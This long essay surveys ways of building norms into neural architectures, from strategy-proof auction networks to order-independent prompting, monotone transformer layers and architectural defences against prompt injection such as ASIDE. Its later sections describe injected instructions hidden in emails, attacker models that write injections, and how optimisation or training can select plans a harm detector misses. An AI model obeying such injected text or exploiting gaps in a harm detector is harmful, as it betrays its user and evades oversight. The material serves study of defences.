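Symmetry doesn't make bidders honest. In an auction where the winner pays the winning bid, someone who values a painting at 100 has good reason to bid less. An auction is strategy-proof if no bidder can ever gain by bidding anything other than the true value, whatever the others do. (The bidder's gain is the value of what the bidder receives minus the price.)

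With a single bidder, an architecture can guarantee this by offering a menu that it fixes before seeing the bid. Take two items, A and B, and this menu: nothing for 0, A for 4, B for 3, or both for 6. The auction reads the bidder's stated values and picks the option that would be best for someone with those values. A bidder who really values A at 6 and B at 4 gets the following results:

| Stated value of A | Stated value of B | Option picked | Price | True gain |
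|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (true) | 4 (true) | both | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | A | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | B | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | both | 6 | 4 |

Lying can only change which option the auction picks, and an honest bid already gets the bidder the best one. For example, a bidder who values A at 3 and B at 2 does best by buying nothing. If they claimed to value each at 20, the auction would sell them both for 6, and they would lose 1. This holds for any menu, so training can change the options and prices without giving anyone a reason to lie.

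*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017) built this into a network called RochetNet. Each menu option is a plane, as in Sill's networks. Its slopes are the probabilities of receiving each item and its constant is minus the price, so its height is the bidder's gain from that option. The network picks the highest plane. The paper also introduced RegretNet, which handles many bidders and doesn't use menus. RegretNet is only trained towards honesty, with a penalty on regret, which is the most a bidder could have gained by lying.

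For one bidder and two items with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, theorists know that a strategy-proof auction can earn at most 0.550. RochetNet reached this maximum, and RegretNet earned 0.554. RegretNet could exceed the maximum because it wasn't exactly strategy-proof, although its average regret was below 0.001. A low average offers little protection if bidders look for the exceptions, as attackers do in malware detection. In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) warn that nobody had verified exactly how strategy-proof RegretNet was, which could leave loopholes for bidders. They developed a way to check this for one set of values at a time.

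The guarantee covers a single sale. If the seller retrains the menu on this year's bids, a regular customer may bid less than an item is worth to them to get lower prices next year.

### Several bidders and one set of items

Menus are harder to use with several bidders. Each bidder's menu may depend on the others' bids but not on the bidder's own. This restriction excludes no strategy-proof auction, according to a 1979 theorem that Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024) cite in *GemNet*.

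Two bidders may pick the same item from their menus. The auction can't resolve this by cutting back what they get, because the second bidder chooses from a menu that depends on the first bidder's bid. If that choice could change the first bidder's share, the first bidder might gain by lying. GemNet penalises such clashes in training and removes any that remain by adjusting prices afterwards. It checks a grid of possible values and uses a Lipschitz bound on the network to add a safety margin that covers the values in between. It was exactly strategy-proof, with revenue slightly below RegretNet's.

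*A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design* (2023) presents a simpler design. Its menu lists complete divisions of the items among all the bidders, so clashes cannot arise. The network computes the menu without seeing any bids. This form excludes some strategy-proof auctions, and GemNet earned more revenue in every setting its designers tested.

Menus also work without money. *MenuNet* (Sun and Yokoo, 2026) assigns students to schools. For each student, a network uses everyone else's preferences to set the chance that each school is available, and the student gets the first available school on their list. Because a student's own list doesn't affect these chances, an honest list is always best, whatever the chances are. Suppose school X has a 20% chance of being available and Y has 90%, and a student values X at 10 and Y at 5. Listing X first is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8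 × 0.9 × 5 = 5.6 on average. Listing Y first, as a cautious student might, is worth only 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 4.7.

Sun and Yokoo's design makes honesty a hard constraint. They also want it to be fair, meaning that few students lose a place to someone with lower priority, and to leave few useful places empty. These two aims can conflict, so fairness is a soft constraint that training balances against filling places.

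### Honesty from a rising curve

Monotonicity can also make honest reporting the best strategy. Suppose a computing centre decides whether to accept a job from the value its owner reports, and never rejects a job because the value is higher. The centre then accepts jobs above some threshold, say 30. If it charges 30 for every accepted job, an owner whose job is worth 50 gains 20 and cannot lower the price by reporting less. An owner whose job is worth 20 could get it accepted by exaggerating, but would lose 10. If acceptance were not monotonic, and the centre accepted jobs reported at 40 but not at 50, the first owner would have a reason to lie.

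*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) gives the general result, dating from 1981, that a monotonic rule with threshold prices makes honesty the best strategy if each participant's private information is a single number. In *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026), Dehghan, Stein and colleagues applied the idea to jobs whose owners report a value, a duration and the resources they need. They used a smooth version of Sill's min-max network, in which a higher value never lowers a job's chances and a longer duration or larger demand never raises them. In a simulation designed to defeat linear rules, the network achieved 97.8% of an upper bound on the total value of completed jobs, compared with 93.8% for a linear rule and 89.0% for first come, first served. The proof assumes that owners cannot lie about when a job arrives.

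In other settings, making honesty the best strategy can sacrifice far more of the total value. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) surveys auctions of many items in which an item's value to a bidder depends on what else the bidder gets. In one important class, the share of the best total value that fast strategy-proof auctions can guarantee shrinks like one over the square root of the number of items. Auctions that don't have to be strategy-proof can guarantee a constant share.

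Under some decision rules, no one can gain by lying about what they want. Suppose three residents want a bus stop at kilometres 1, 4 and 9 of a road, and the town builds it at the middle request, 4. The resident at 9 cannot move it closer by exaggerating. If the town used the average, that resident could ask for kilometre 22 and get the stop at (1 + 4 + 22)/3 = 9. Choosing the middle request also minimises the total distance to the stop, and the rule is anonymous because the result doesn't depend on who made which request.

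### The common form

Each of these norms names a change to the recorded inputs and limits what may happen to the result:

| Norm | Change to the inputs | Limit on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not penalise merit | a merit rises | the score may not fall |
| Favour the less fortunate | a hardship rises | the score may not fall |
| Punish in proportion | a felony replaces a misdemeanour | the predicted risk may not fall |
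| Anonymity | voters exchange ballots | the result may not change |
| Neutrality | candidates exchange names | the result must exchange them too |
| Truthful bidding | a false bid replaces the true one | the bidder's gain may not rise |

A designer can impose these norms before seeing any data because none of them requires knowing the right score, the best candidate or the fair price. To write a norm against cruelty or deceit as a shape or a symmetry, someone would first have to specify which change in the recorded inputs makes an act crueller or a statement more deceptive.

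## Built-in structure in language models

A language model receives text instead of labelled columns, but the software that assembles the text usually has some information about it, such as which passages are competing answers and which came from an email. Researchers have used this information to build structure into language models, and in one case the structure provides an exact guarantee.

### Answers without an order

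The order of a model's input often affects its output when it shouldn't. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, give an example in which Llama 2 answered a multiple-choice question correctly but got it wrong when they reversed the options. They point out that a model with a slight preference for the first candidate would treat job applicants unfairly. (In Roy and colleagues' résumé tests, two of the four models seemed to prefer the second.)

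A model's answer can change even if the correct option stays where it is. In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) showed a model a picture of a clock and asked which cartoon character was on it. The model correctly picked Mickey Mouse, the second option, but switched to Bugs Bunny when they shuffled the three wrong options around it. On 191 questions about images, with lettered options, the model was right 40% of the time on average, but it was right in every order on only 7% of the questions.

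A transformer's attention does not by itself account for the order of tokens. For each token, it assigns weights to the tokens visible from that position and takes the weighted average of their contributions. If three visible tokens have weights of 4, 3 and 1 and contributions of 10, 2 and 6, the result is (4 × 10 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 6)/8 = 6.5, whatever order the tokens come in.

Two other parts of the design give the model information about token order. Each token has a position number, which influences the weights, and a mask limits each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. *Set-LLM* (2025) cites a proof that a model can reconstruct the whole order from the mask alone, so removing the position numbers would not remove the order information.

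McIlroy-Young and colleagues' method, Set-Based Prompting, changes both. In this small example, A is the question, B and C are two possible answers of one token each, and D is the text that follows:

| Token | Ordinary position | Ordinary view | Set-Based position | Set-Based view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | A | 1 | A |
| B | 2 | A, B | 2 | A, B |
| C | 3 | A, B, C | 2 | A, C |
| D | 4 | A, B, C, D | 3 | A, B, C, D |

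Swapping B and C in the ordinary model moves C to position 2, where it can no longer attend to B. With Set-Based Prompting, the swap doesn't change the last two columns. Longer answers all start at the same position number, and the text after them continues from the end of the longest.

The proof has three cases, depending on a token's position. A token before the answers can't attend to them, so their order can't affect it. A token inside an answer can attend only to the text before the answers and the earlier part of its own answer. A token after the answers can attend to all of them, but it adds up the same contributions with the same weights whatever their order. The first layer's output for each token is therefore the same as before the swap. That output is the input to the second layer, so the same argument applies to every later layer, and the probabilities of the next word don't change.

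The output cannot depend on the order of the passages that the software has marked as interchangeable. This is true whatever the model's weights are, so it is guaranteed by construction, like anonymity in a voting network.

A model can still be biased in other ways. One that always picked the longest résumé would satisfy the guarantee. Labels such as "Candidate 1" reintroduce the order, because they are part of the text. McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore removed the numbers from the answers. When they put the numbers back, accuracy improved but the guarantee no longer held.

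The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. A computer that rounds to three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, but 101 if it first adds 0.4 to 0.4 and then adds 100. Cheng and colleagues list such rounding as a third cause of order effects, with a much smaller effect than the position numbers and the mask.

### Recovering the lost accuracy

McIlroy-Young and colleagues applied Set-Based Prompting to models from the GPT-2, Llama and Mistral families without retraining them. On 9,741 common-sense questions, they compared its accuracy with that of the unmodified models, which saw the answers in normal and reversed order. For every model but one, accuracy with the method fell between the share of questions that the unmodified model got right in both orders and the share it got right in at least one. On a set of exam questions, they tried all 24 orders of the four answers with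 some of the models. With the method, the Llama 2 models did about as well as they had without it in a typical order, or better, while the Llama 3 models did only as well as they had in their worst order.

They suggest several reasons for the loss: the model does less computation, it can't compare an answer with the others while reading it, and such position numbers never appeared in its training. The guarantee would still hold if the answers were visible to each other, as long as the position numbers alone determined which tokens were visible. McIlroy-Young and colleagues hid the answers from each other to keep the input closer to the models' training data. When Cheng and colleagues made an image and a question interchangeable, making them visible to each other usually gave better accuracy than hiding them.

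If unfamiliar input is the main problem, training should help. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained two Llama 2 models on exam questions in the new format, using the loss

L = max(0, 1 − (p − n))

where p is the average log-probability per token of the right answer and n is that of the best wrong answer. If p is −1.2 and n is −1.5, the model already prefers the right answer, but the loss is still 0.7, so training continues to widen the gap. The usual loss rewards only a high p, and training with it made the models less accurate.

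Training with the new loss improved accuracy even on the common-sense questions, which were not part of the training. Both models now answered more of these questions correctly than before, even when the earlier count included every question they had got right in at least one of two orders. Some of this gain may come from general practice with multiple-choice questions, since the models had no such practice before the earlier count. Training barely affected the base model's ability to predict ordinary text.

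The method worked less well for summaries. Brown and McIlroy took twenty sentences from an aviation supplier's annual report, divided them into four groups, and had a model treat the groups as interchangeable. The resulting summary listed the company's cost-cutting measures but left out what the company does. Training on exam questions did not fix this. Brown and McIlroy attribute that to a training goal that didn't suit summaries. Another likely reason is that the paragraphs of a report have a meaningful order, so the groups were not really interchangeable.

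Later designs reduce this drawback in other ways. *Set-LLM* builds the symmetry into the model and reports no loss of performance. Cheng and colleagues trained only the attention layers of a modified model to reproduce the original model's preferences among the answers. On average over their tests, the resulting model was correct in every order 2 to 4 percentage points more often than one trained on the right answers. It also did about as well as, or better than, a majority vote over the original model's answers in several orders, and it needs only one run.

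### A layer that preserves rankings

Most norms concern what the text means, which is harder to specify than the order of two résumés. For example, a model shouldn't become more permissive because someone adds a safety instruction or describes a risk as more severe. In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) treat this requirement as a kind of monotonicity and build it into part of a transformer.

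Each transformer layer contains attention, followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Let h be the list of numbers that represents a token at that point. Cooper and colleagues replaced the feed-forward step with

F(h) = h + A⁺g(Ah)

Here A is a fixed matrix. Each of its rows is a direction that they call a semantic axis, which might represent how severe a risk is. Ah gives the token's score on each axis. The function g is a monotonic network with non-negative weights, and it calculates how much each score should change. A⁺ converts those changes back into a change in h, and satisfies AA⁺ = I, where I is the identity matrix. The new scores are therefore

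AF(h) = Ah + g(Ah)

Both terms on the right are monotonic in the old scores, so if one version of a token scores at least as high as another on every axis before the step, it still does afterwards.

If each token has two numbers and the single axis is A = (1, −1), a token's score is its first number minus its second, and A⁺ is the column (0.5, −0.5). If g returns any positive score unchanged, the step turns the token (3, 1), with a score of 2, into (4, 0), with a score of 4. It turns (4, 1), with a score of 3, into (5.5, −0.5), with a score of 6. The second number falls in both cases, which the guarantee allows because it covers only the ranking of the scores.

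Cooper and colleagues describe two ways to choose the axes. A designer can write pairs of prompts in which one is stronger, such as "The medication has side effects" and a version that mentions severe side effects and medical supervision. The designer then trains a linear classifier on these pairs to get an axis. The designer can also take directions from existing classifiers. Either way, the guarantee applies to whatever the classifier has learned. The stronger medication prompt is also longer, for example, so an axis learned from pairs like this could partly measure length. Cooper and colleagues do not specify which axes their test model used.

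### What the monotone layers were tested on

The guarantee covers only one feed-forward step. Cooper and colleagues left attention unconstrained so that a word like "not" could reverse the meaning of a sentence. But attention can also reverse a ranking when it shouldn't. If it turned every score s into 5 − s, scores of 2 and 4 would become 3 and 1, and the next monotone step would preserve the reversed ranking. As with the malware detectors in which only the last layer was constrained, the guarantee doesn't extend to the model's overall output, and Cooper and colleagues don't claim that it does. An added safety instruction could still make the model's answer less cautious.

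Their evidence is a test of robustness. They trained a standard and a monotone version of T5-small, a model with 60 million parameters, on summarisation. The main attack replaces up to five tokens in an article. It uses the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the loss is to each token, to choose the replacements that should increase the loss most.

| Model | Summary quality (ROUGE-L) | Successful attacks | Average damage |
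|---|---|---|---|
| Original T5-small | 26.6 | 69% | 21.3% |
| Fine-tuned, standard | 25.0 | 63% | 16.2% |
| Fine-tuned, monotone | 24.2 | 19% | 5.2% |

ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the model's summary in the same order. The monotone model scored only slightly lower than the standard one, and with 200 articles the difference is within the margin of error. The fairest comparison of attack rates is between the two fine-tuned models (63% and 19%), but the abstract compares 19% with the original model's 69%.

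Cooper and colleagues tested the attacks on 100 articles and counted an attack as successful if it made the summary more than 10% worse. They define this in one place as a fall in ROUGE-L and in another as a rise in the model's loss. The figures for average damage fit the second definition, since a rise of 0.14 on the monotone model's loss of about 2.5 is between 5% and 6%. Under either definition, the attack makes the summary poor rather than dangerous. They also claim better resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, but their experiments include no harmful requests, and T5-small isn't trained to refuse any.

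There are also reasons to doubt that monotonicity caused the improvement. Besides the signs of its weights, the monotone model differs from the standard one in the form of its feed-forward step and in how training starts. A version with the same form but unrestricted weights in g would separate these effects. Cooper and colleagues repeated the attack with two more random seeds and got identical results, but they attacked the same trained models each time.

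Cooper and colleagues explain this result by arguing that parts of g reach a flat region where the gradient almost disappears, which leaves the attack with little information. More damaging replacements might therefore exist that this attack would have trouble finding. Finding replacements on a different model and trying them on this one would be a good check. Cooper and colleagues also tried an attack that adds the same few tokens to every article, but it raised the loss of all three models by less than 1%, which is too little to settle the question.

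### Rotating the words that should not be obeyed

An assistant that summarises email has to read every message, but it should take instructions only from its user. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in text that the model will process, hoping the model will follow it. A standard transformer makes such attacks easier because it converts a word into the same numbers whether it comes from the user or from a stranger's email.

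Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give each word two representations. Words in instructions keep their usual numbers, called an embedding. For words in data, such as emails, the model takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃)

The rotation turns (3, 1, 0, 2), for example, into (−1, 3, −2, 0). The new vector has the same length as the original and is perpendicular to it. The rotation adds no weights to the model. The surrounding software labels text as data based on its source, so the author of an email cannot change its label, whatever the email contains.

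Zverev and colleagues then trained six models on about 52,000 examples of following instructions, none of which contained an attack. For comparison, they trained standard versions on the same examples, using special markers and a prompt to identify the data. In one of the models, they tested how well a linear classifier could tell instructions from data using the numbers inside the network. With ASIDE, the classifier was perfect at the start of the network and remained more accurate than in the standard version throughout. In the standard version, it could reliably tell the two apart only after several layers.

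To measure the effect on behaviour, they placed an unrelated instruction either among the user's instructions or in the data. A model gets a high separation score if it carries out the instruction in the first case but not in the second. The score rose from 68.7% to 81.0% for Llama 2 7B, from 67.3% to 80.9% for Llama 2 13B, from 41.8% to 64.1% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 45.3% to 71.4% for Qwen3 8B. Llama 3.1 8B reached 83.1%, and Mistral 7B had the largest gain, 44.1 points.

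Each cell in the next table gives the standard version's result, then ASIDE's. The first column of results covers instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other text. The second covers a command, added at the end of the data, to print a certain word. The last gives the share of the unrelated instructions that the model carried out when it was supposed to.

| Model | Hidden instruction obeyed | Added command obeyed | Proper instruction obeyed |
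|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0% → 4.8% | 44.3% → 43.7% | 38.8% → 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.8% → 3.0% | 45.3% → 31.4% | 60.3% → 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6% → 4.1% | 43.3% → 41.3% | 70.3% → 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3% → 14.5% | 60.3% → 34.7% | 71.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.2% → 2.8% | 47.0% → 8.1% | 58.9% → 66.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.1% → 0.5% | 33.4% → 9.6% | 45.0% → 25.3% |

ASIDE reduced both attack rates in every model, but by very different amounts. It hardly helped Llama 2 7B against the added command, and when the command appeared both before and after the data, that model followed it slightly more often with ASIDE than without. Mistral 7B became much safer but also failed to follow three quarters of the instructions it should have followed. Zverev and colleagues suspect that the measure of instruction-following is flawed, because every model scored within three points of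 its standard version on a general test of answer quality.

The rotation seems to cause the improvement. Giving the words of an injected instruction their usual embeddings, with everything else unchanged, made the model carry out the instruction almost twice as often.

### Why the model can still obey the data

ASIDE guarantees that every word labelled as data enters the network in rotated form, but not what the network does with it. Training could set the first layer's weights to reverse the rotation, or later layers could ignore the difference. A model with this architecture could therefore still obey instructions in every email it reads. Zverev and colleagues found that their trained models had not undone the rotation and that its effects lasted through all the layers, but this depends on the trained weights, which further training could change.

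Set-Based Prompting can give a guarantee because it withholds the order of the answers from the network, so no setting of the weights can use that order. ASIDE instead supplies information, and training determines whether the model uses it.

An email assistant needs the user's emails to summarize them, so its designer can't withhold them. If a sender writes that a meeting has moved to Tuesday, the assistant should report that. If a sender asks the assistant to forward the user's inbox, the assistant may report the request but must not carry it out. The output should therefore depend on the email's content as information but not as instructions, whereas swapping two résumés shouldn't affect the output at all.

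### Tests on larger models

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, a more capable model with 20 billion parameters. The modified model did nearly as well as the original on a set of hard exam questions, scoring 71.7% compared with 72.0%. But when the prompt began with five solved examples, it scored 52.1%, compared with the original's 68.3%. It also had trouble calling external tools, completing only 10% of the legitimate tasks on one test of agents and almost none on three others.

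The exam prompts contained no text labelled as data, so the model rotated nothing, and the damage must come from the training that teaches it to use the rotation. Shilov and colleagues suspect the narrow training data, which consisted of single requests without solved examples or longer conversations. ASIDE may do better with broader training, but nobody has yet shown this at that scale.

Shilov and colleagues' own method changes far less of the model. Attention is divided into units called heads, each with its own weights for the tokens available to it. The method multiplies the weights for untrusted text by a learned factor between 0 and 1, separately for each head. If a head gives equal weight to the user's request and an injected instruction, a factor of 0.1 for the instruction changes the split from 50:50 to about 91:9. Other heads can still use the untrusted text normally. Training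 sets only 18,432 of these factors in GPT-OSS-20B. On the exam questions with solved examples, the model scored 67.2%, close to the original.

They then trained another language model to write injections that would get past each defence. The best attacker succeeded in 97% of cases against the undefended model, 85% against a version trained to resist injections, and 10% against the version with learned factors. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%. However, an attack that used access to the weights and was developed specifically against the new method still reached a 50% success rate, with roughly three times the computation it needed against the undefended model.

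*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) also builds labels for each token's source into the transformer. Two attacks that use the model's weights succeeded about half the time against an undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and 1.4% and 0.9% of the time against the defended version. The paper attributes the drop to the fact that no wording can change a token's label, but the remaining successes show that the model sometimes obeys text even when the label is correct.

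*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) concludes that a defence inside the model "can only be measured and pushed down, never guaranteed". Its proof concerns a boundary outside the model that determines which actions the system may take.

### A proposal for moral attention

Some writers want to go beyond obedience and build moral sensitivity into the architecture. *Morality in AI* (Bombaerts, Delisse and Kaymak, 2025) starts from the philosopher Iris Murdoch's view that moral progress depends on looking at other people justly and lovingly. In Murdoch's best-known example, a woman considers her daughter-in-law vulgar and undignified. She suspects that she is being unfair, looks again, and comes to see the younger woman as refreshingly simple and spontaneous.

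Bombaerts and colleagues propose to represent this change of view as a vector. They would subtract the embedding of "vulgar" from that of "refreshingly simple", do the same for the other pairs of words, and average the differences. Adding the result to a person's embedding should move the model towards a more generous view of that person. They also suggest adjusting attention to give more weight to signs of vulnerability or injustice, and changing the rewards and losses used in training, though this last change would be ordinary training rather than built-in structure.

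As evidence, Bombaerts and colleagues cite studies that found directions in embeddings corresponding to moral ideas such as fairness and purity. These studies suggest that the models contain information about moral language, but not that shifting an embedding would make a model behave better. Bombaerts and colleagues did not test their proposal, which they describe as theoretical and not detailed enough to implement. They also acknowledge that it might change only a model's style, and that Murdoch offers little guidance on how to respond lovingly to a violent dictator.

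Even if a designer added the vector to every person's embedding, later layers could cancel its effect, so like ASIDE's rotation, it would not guarantee the intended behaviour. If it did work every time, it would soften accurate criticism as well as unfair criticism. For example, someone who asks whether to lend money to a dishonest relative needs a model that can recognise the dishonesty.

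## Where the morally relevant variables come from

A network has to infer harm, consent and deception from its input, and it may infer them wrongly. For example, to warn someone about a dishonest relative, a model has to recognise the dishonesty from the text, because the input doesn't label it. Other variables are given directly in the input, such as a molecule's coordinates, which change in a known way when the molecule turns, or the number of months overdue in a bank's table.

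### A perfect rule with an imperfect detector

A norm-following model therefore has two parts. An encoder φ turns the input x into an estimate of the relevant variable, such as a harm score between 0 and 1. A constrained head g turns the estimate into a decision, so the whole model is g(φ(x)). Suppose that g refuses every request with a score of at least 0.5, whatever the weights are. It is easy to confuse the guarantee with the norm:

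- Guarantee: if φ(x) ≥ 0.5, the model refuses x.
- Norm: if x is harmful, the model refuses x.

The architecture ensures the guarantee. The norm also requires that φ(x) ≥ 0.5 for every harmful x, and φ can only learn this from examples. The model accepts exactly those harmful requests that φ scores below 0.5. Suppose φ misses 1% of harmful requests in training, and 30% after people start asking about a kind of harm that was rare in the training data:

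| | Harmful requests | Reported by φ | Refused by g | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training | 1,000 | 990 | 990 | 10 |
| After the shift | 1,000 | 700 | 700 | 300 |

The head refuses everything that φ reports in both rows, so its guarantee holds throughout, but the norm now fails in 30% of harmful cases. (A Hamiltonian network that conserves a wrongly learned energy has the same problem.)

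The miss rate can rise this much if φ has learned something that merely accompanied harm in the training data. *Do You CARE to Generalize* (2026) studies this problem in concept directions, which are patterns in a language model's internal activity that researchers use to measure or strengthen a concept. If the setting of the training examples predicts their labels well, a direction can reach high training accuracy by encoding the setting instead of the concept. For example, if most toxic comments in the training data were about one group, a "toxicity" direction might partly detect mentions of that group. The paper tests for this by weakening, removing or reversing the link between setting and label.

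### Why optimisation finds the misses

A miss rate of 1% describes requests that arrive at random, but a user who wants a harmful answer can keep rewording the request. If each version has an independent 1% chance of getting past φ, the chance that at least one gets past is about 10% with ten versions and 63% with a hundred. With a miss rate of 30%, it is 97% with ten versions.

The same thing can happen when nobody intends harm. Suppose an assistant compares 1,000 plans for a task, 100 of them harmful, and φ misses one of the harmful ones. The head permits the 900 harmless plans and the one that φ missed. If the assistant picked one of these at random, it would pick the harmful plan 1 time in 901. But harmful plans are often shortcuts. If every harmful plan completes the task better than every harmless one, an assistant that picks the best permitted plan will always pick the one that φ missed.

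Training can also change φ. If training rewards completed tasks and adjusts all the weights, it can increase the reward by lowering the harm scores of requests that the head would otherwise refuse. The constraint on g doesn't prevent this, because it only governs what g does with a given score. Freezing φ prevents it, but the rest of the model can still learn to produce plans that φ misjudges.

### Rewards built from named scores

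A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. A designer can make the reward model rate several named qualities and add up the ratings with weights that cannot be negative:

R = 0.5 × helpfulness + 0.3 × honesty + 0.2 × harmlessness

This is a monotonic head. Whatever values training gives the three weights, raising an answer's honesty rating while the other ratings stay the same never lowers its reward. That rules out a real fault, but a high rating on one quality can still make up for a low rating on another. Ratings of 9, 3 and 8 give a reward of 7.0, while a less helpful but much more honest answer with ratings of 5, 9 and 8 gets 6.8. Using the lowest rating as the reward would reverse the order, giving the first answer 3 and the second 5. The minimum is also monotonic, so monotonicity doesn't determine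 which trade-offs are acceptable.

Neither version protects against errors in the ratings. Suppose a rating is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If training favours the best-rated of ten answers, that answer's rating is on average 2.2 above the mean, and half of this excess is error. With a hundred answers, the excess rises to 3.5, and half is still error. If a shift in the data then triples the error's standard deviation, the best-rated of a hundred answers is rated on average 7.9 above the mean, but its true quality is only 0.8 above. These figures don't depend on the weights, because the errors are already in the ratings.

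### Genes and concepts that don't exist yet

Designers fix a network's architecture before training, when the network has no concept of harm that they could attach a rule to. The alignment researcher Alex Turner makes a similar argument about genes in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022).

Turner begins with an AI that is supposed to value trees. It will learn some concept of a tree, but nobody knows before training which part of the network will contain that concept, so nobody can write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are. The same difficulty applies to genes and the brain. Genes help to build the whole brain, but the concept of death forms during a person's life, and probably not in a place that is predictable from the genes. Turner infers that genes cannot contain a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with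 fear, or circuits that detect thoughts about one's family, someone's higher status or cheating on a partner.

Genes can use signals that arrive at predictable places, such as those from the retina. For example, a circuit connected there could respond to cute faces.

Genes could specify where to find a concept if it formed in roughly the same place in everyone's brain. Turner objects that people born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss that concept in blind people, who would then lack any concern for others that the circuit was meant to produce. Turner put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at about 4%, raised it to 8% after a discussion, and later lowered it to 3%.

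A concept can also be found by using examples instead of location. Genes could in principle encode the equivalent of ten pictures of trees, and the brain could later connect a circuit to whichever neuron responded to them most strongly. Researchers look for concept directions in language models in a similar way. The method has the weakness described above, since the neuron might respond to something else the ten pictures share.

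### Crude signals that train a detector

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, calls this difficulty a symbol grounding problem in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* and proposes a solution. In his account, genes specify circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex and several other areas learn from scratch. The genes can provide an output in a known place and a crude signal that trains it to respond to the right concepts, so they don't have to locate those concepts after the brain has learned them.

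Byrnes uses goslings as an example. A gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and follows it from then on. Byrnes suggests that a simple visual circuit reacts to anything roughly mother-like during those hours. The circuit's signal trains a detector to give a high score to whatever the gosling is looking at. The training then stops permanently, and other innate circuits can use the detector's output because its location is fixed.

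In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (latest version 2026), Byrnes applies the idea to the fear of spiders. An innate circuit detects rough patterns of skittering movement. It reacts to some harmless spiders and misses some venomous ones that keep still. A learned predictor connects the reaction to the concept of a spider, so a person also becomes nervous when told there is a spider behind them. When the circuit reacts, attention also jumps to the spider, which keeps the predictor from linking the fear to whatever the person was daydreaming about.

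Other people's feelings are harder, because no sense organ detects them. Byrnes suggests that a predictor that has learned to trigger a cringe when someone punches us in the stomach also responds weakly when we see someone else punched. Innate circuits could use this weak response, together with signs that another person is present, to produce compassion or spite. Byrnes is confident about the basic ingredients but calls the accounts of particular social instincts speculative.

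### What newly hatched chicks prefer

Experiments on chicks support the idea of crude inborn signals. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (2005), Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato hatched 765 chicks in darkness and gave each a choice between two animations made of 13 points of light. The chicks spent more time near a walking hen than near a rigid rotating figure or points that moved at random. But they showed no preference for the hen over a walking cat, a potential predator, or over a scrambled version of the hen that didn't resemble any animal.

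So the inborn preference is roughly for things that move like a vertebrate. That is usually enough, because the first such thing a chick meets is nearly always its mother. Learning supplies the details, and can attach a chick to very unsuitable objects. In experiments reviewed in *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026), 15 minutes with a rotating, illuminated red box or blue cylinder gave chicks a preference for it that lasted at least two days. *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain* cites lesion experiments suggesting that the inborn preferences and the learning depend on different brain areas, as we would expect if one system trains the other.

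Turner doesn't think imprinting refutes the argument, because imprinting starts from things the animal can see directly. When a commenter suggested that genes use rough proxies, Turner asked what proxy could reliably pick out "someone is cheating me". Another commenter pointed out that animals had circuits for hunger and danger long before they had a cortex, so a cortex that learns to predict the body's state would connect its concepts to those older circuits without any search. Turner expected some of this to happen but wanted evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.

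Both sides accept that genes influence values through simple signals and learning. They disagree about how reliably learning produces detectors for the right concept, and the evidence from chicks can't settle that for a concept like cheating.

Turner's view suggests leaving concepts such as harm out of the architecture and instead shaping the rewards and experiences from which values develop. On Byrnes's view, the architecture could do more. It could reserve an output for the norm, supply the crude signals that train that output, and control what the network attends to and when the training stops. In both cases φ is learned, so no setting of g can make it correct. A gosling that has become attached to a boot still follows the rule "stay close to mother", but its φ identifies the boot as its mother.

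Deciding when to stop training the detector is difficult. A reader of Byrnes's series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* pointed out that a learning system's internal representations keep changing, so a detector that reads them must keep learning or it will gradually lose accuracy. But a detector that keeps learning can also learn to stop reporting harm, if reporting it reduces the system's reward.

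### Decisions that pass through named concepts

Designers have some advantages over genes. They can label thousands of examples of a concept and inspect the network after training. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) uses such labels to control what a decision depends on. In its model for grading arthritis from X-rays, the encoder first scores named concepts such as bone spurs, and the head receives only those scores. A doctor who disagrees with a score can correct it, and the head then recalculates the grade. The paper's models were about as accurate as ordinary networks.

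For a norm, the concepts might be harm, consent and deception, and a monotonic head would turn their scores into a decision. The decision would depend only on those three concepts, provided that each score contained information about its own concept and nothing else. Researchers call any additional information in the scores leakage.

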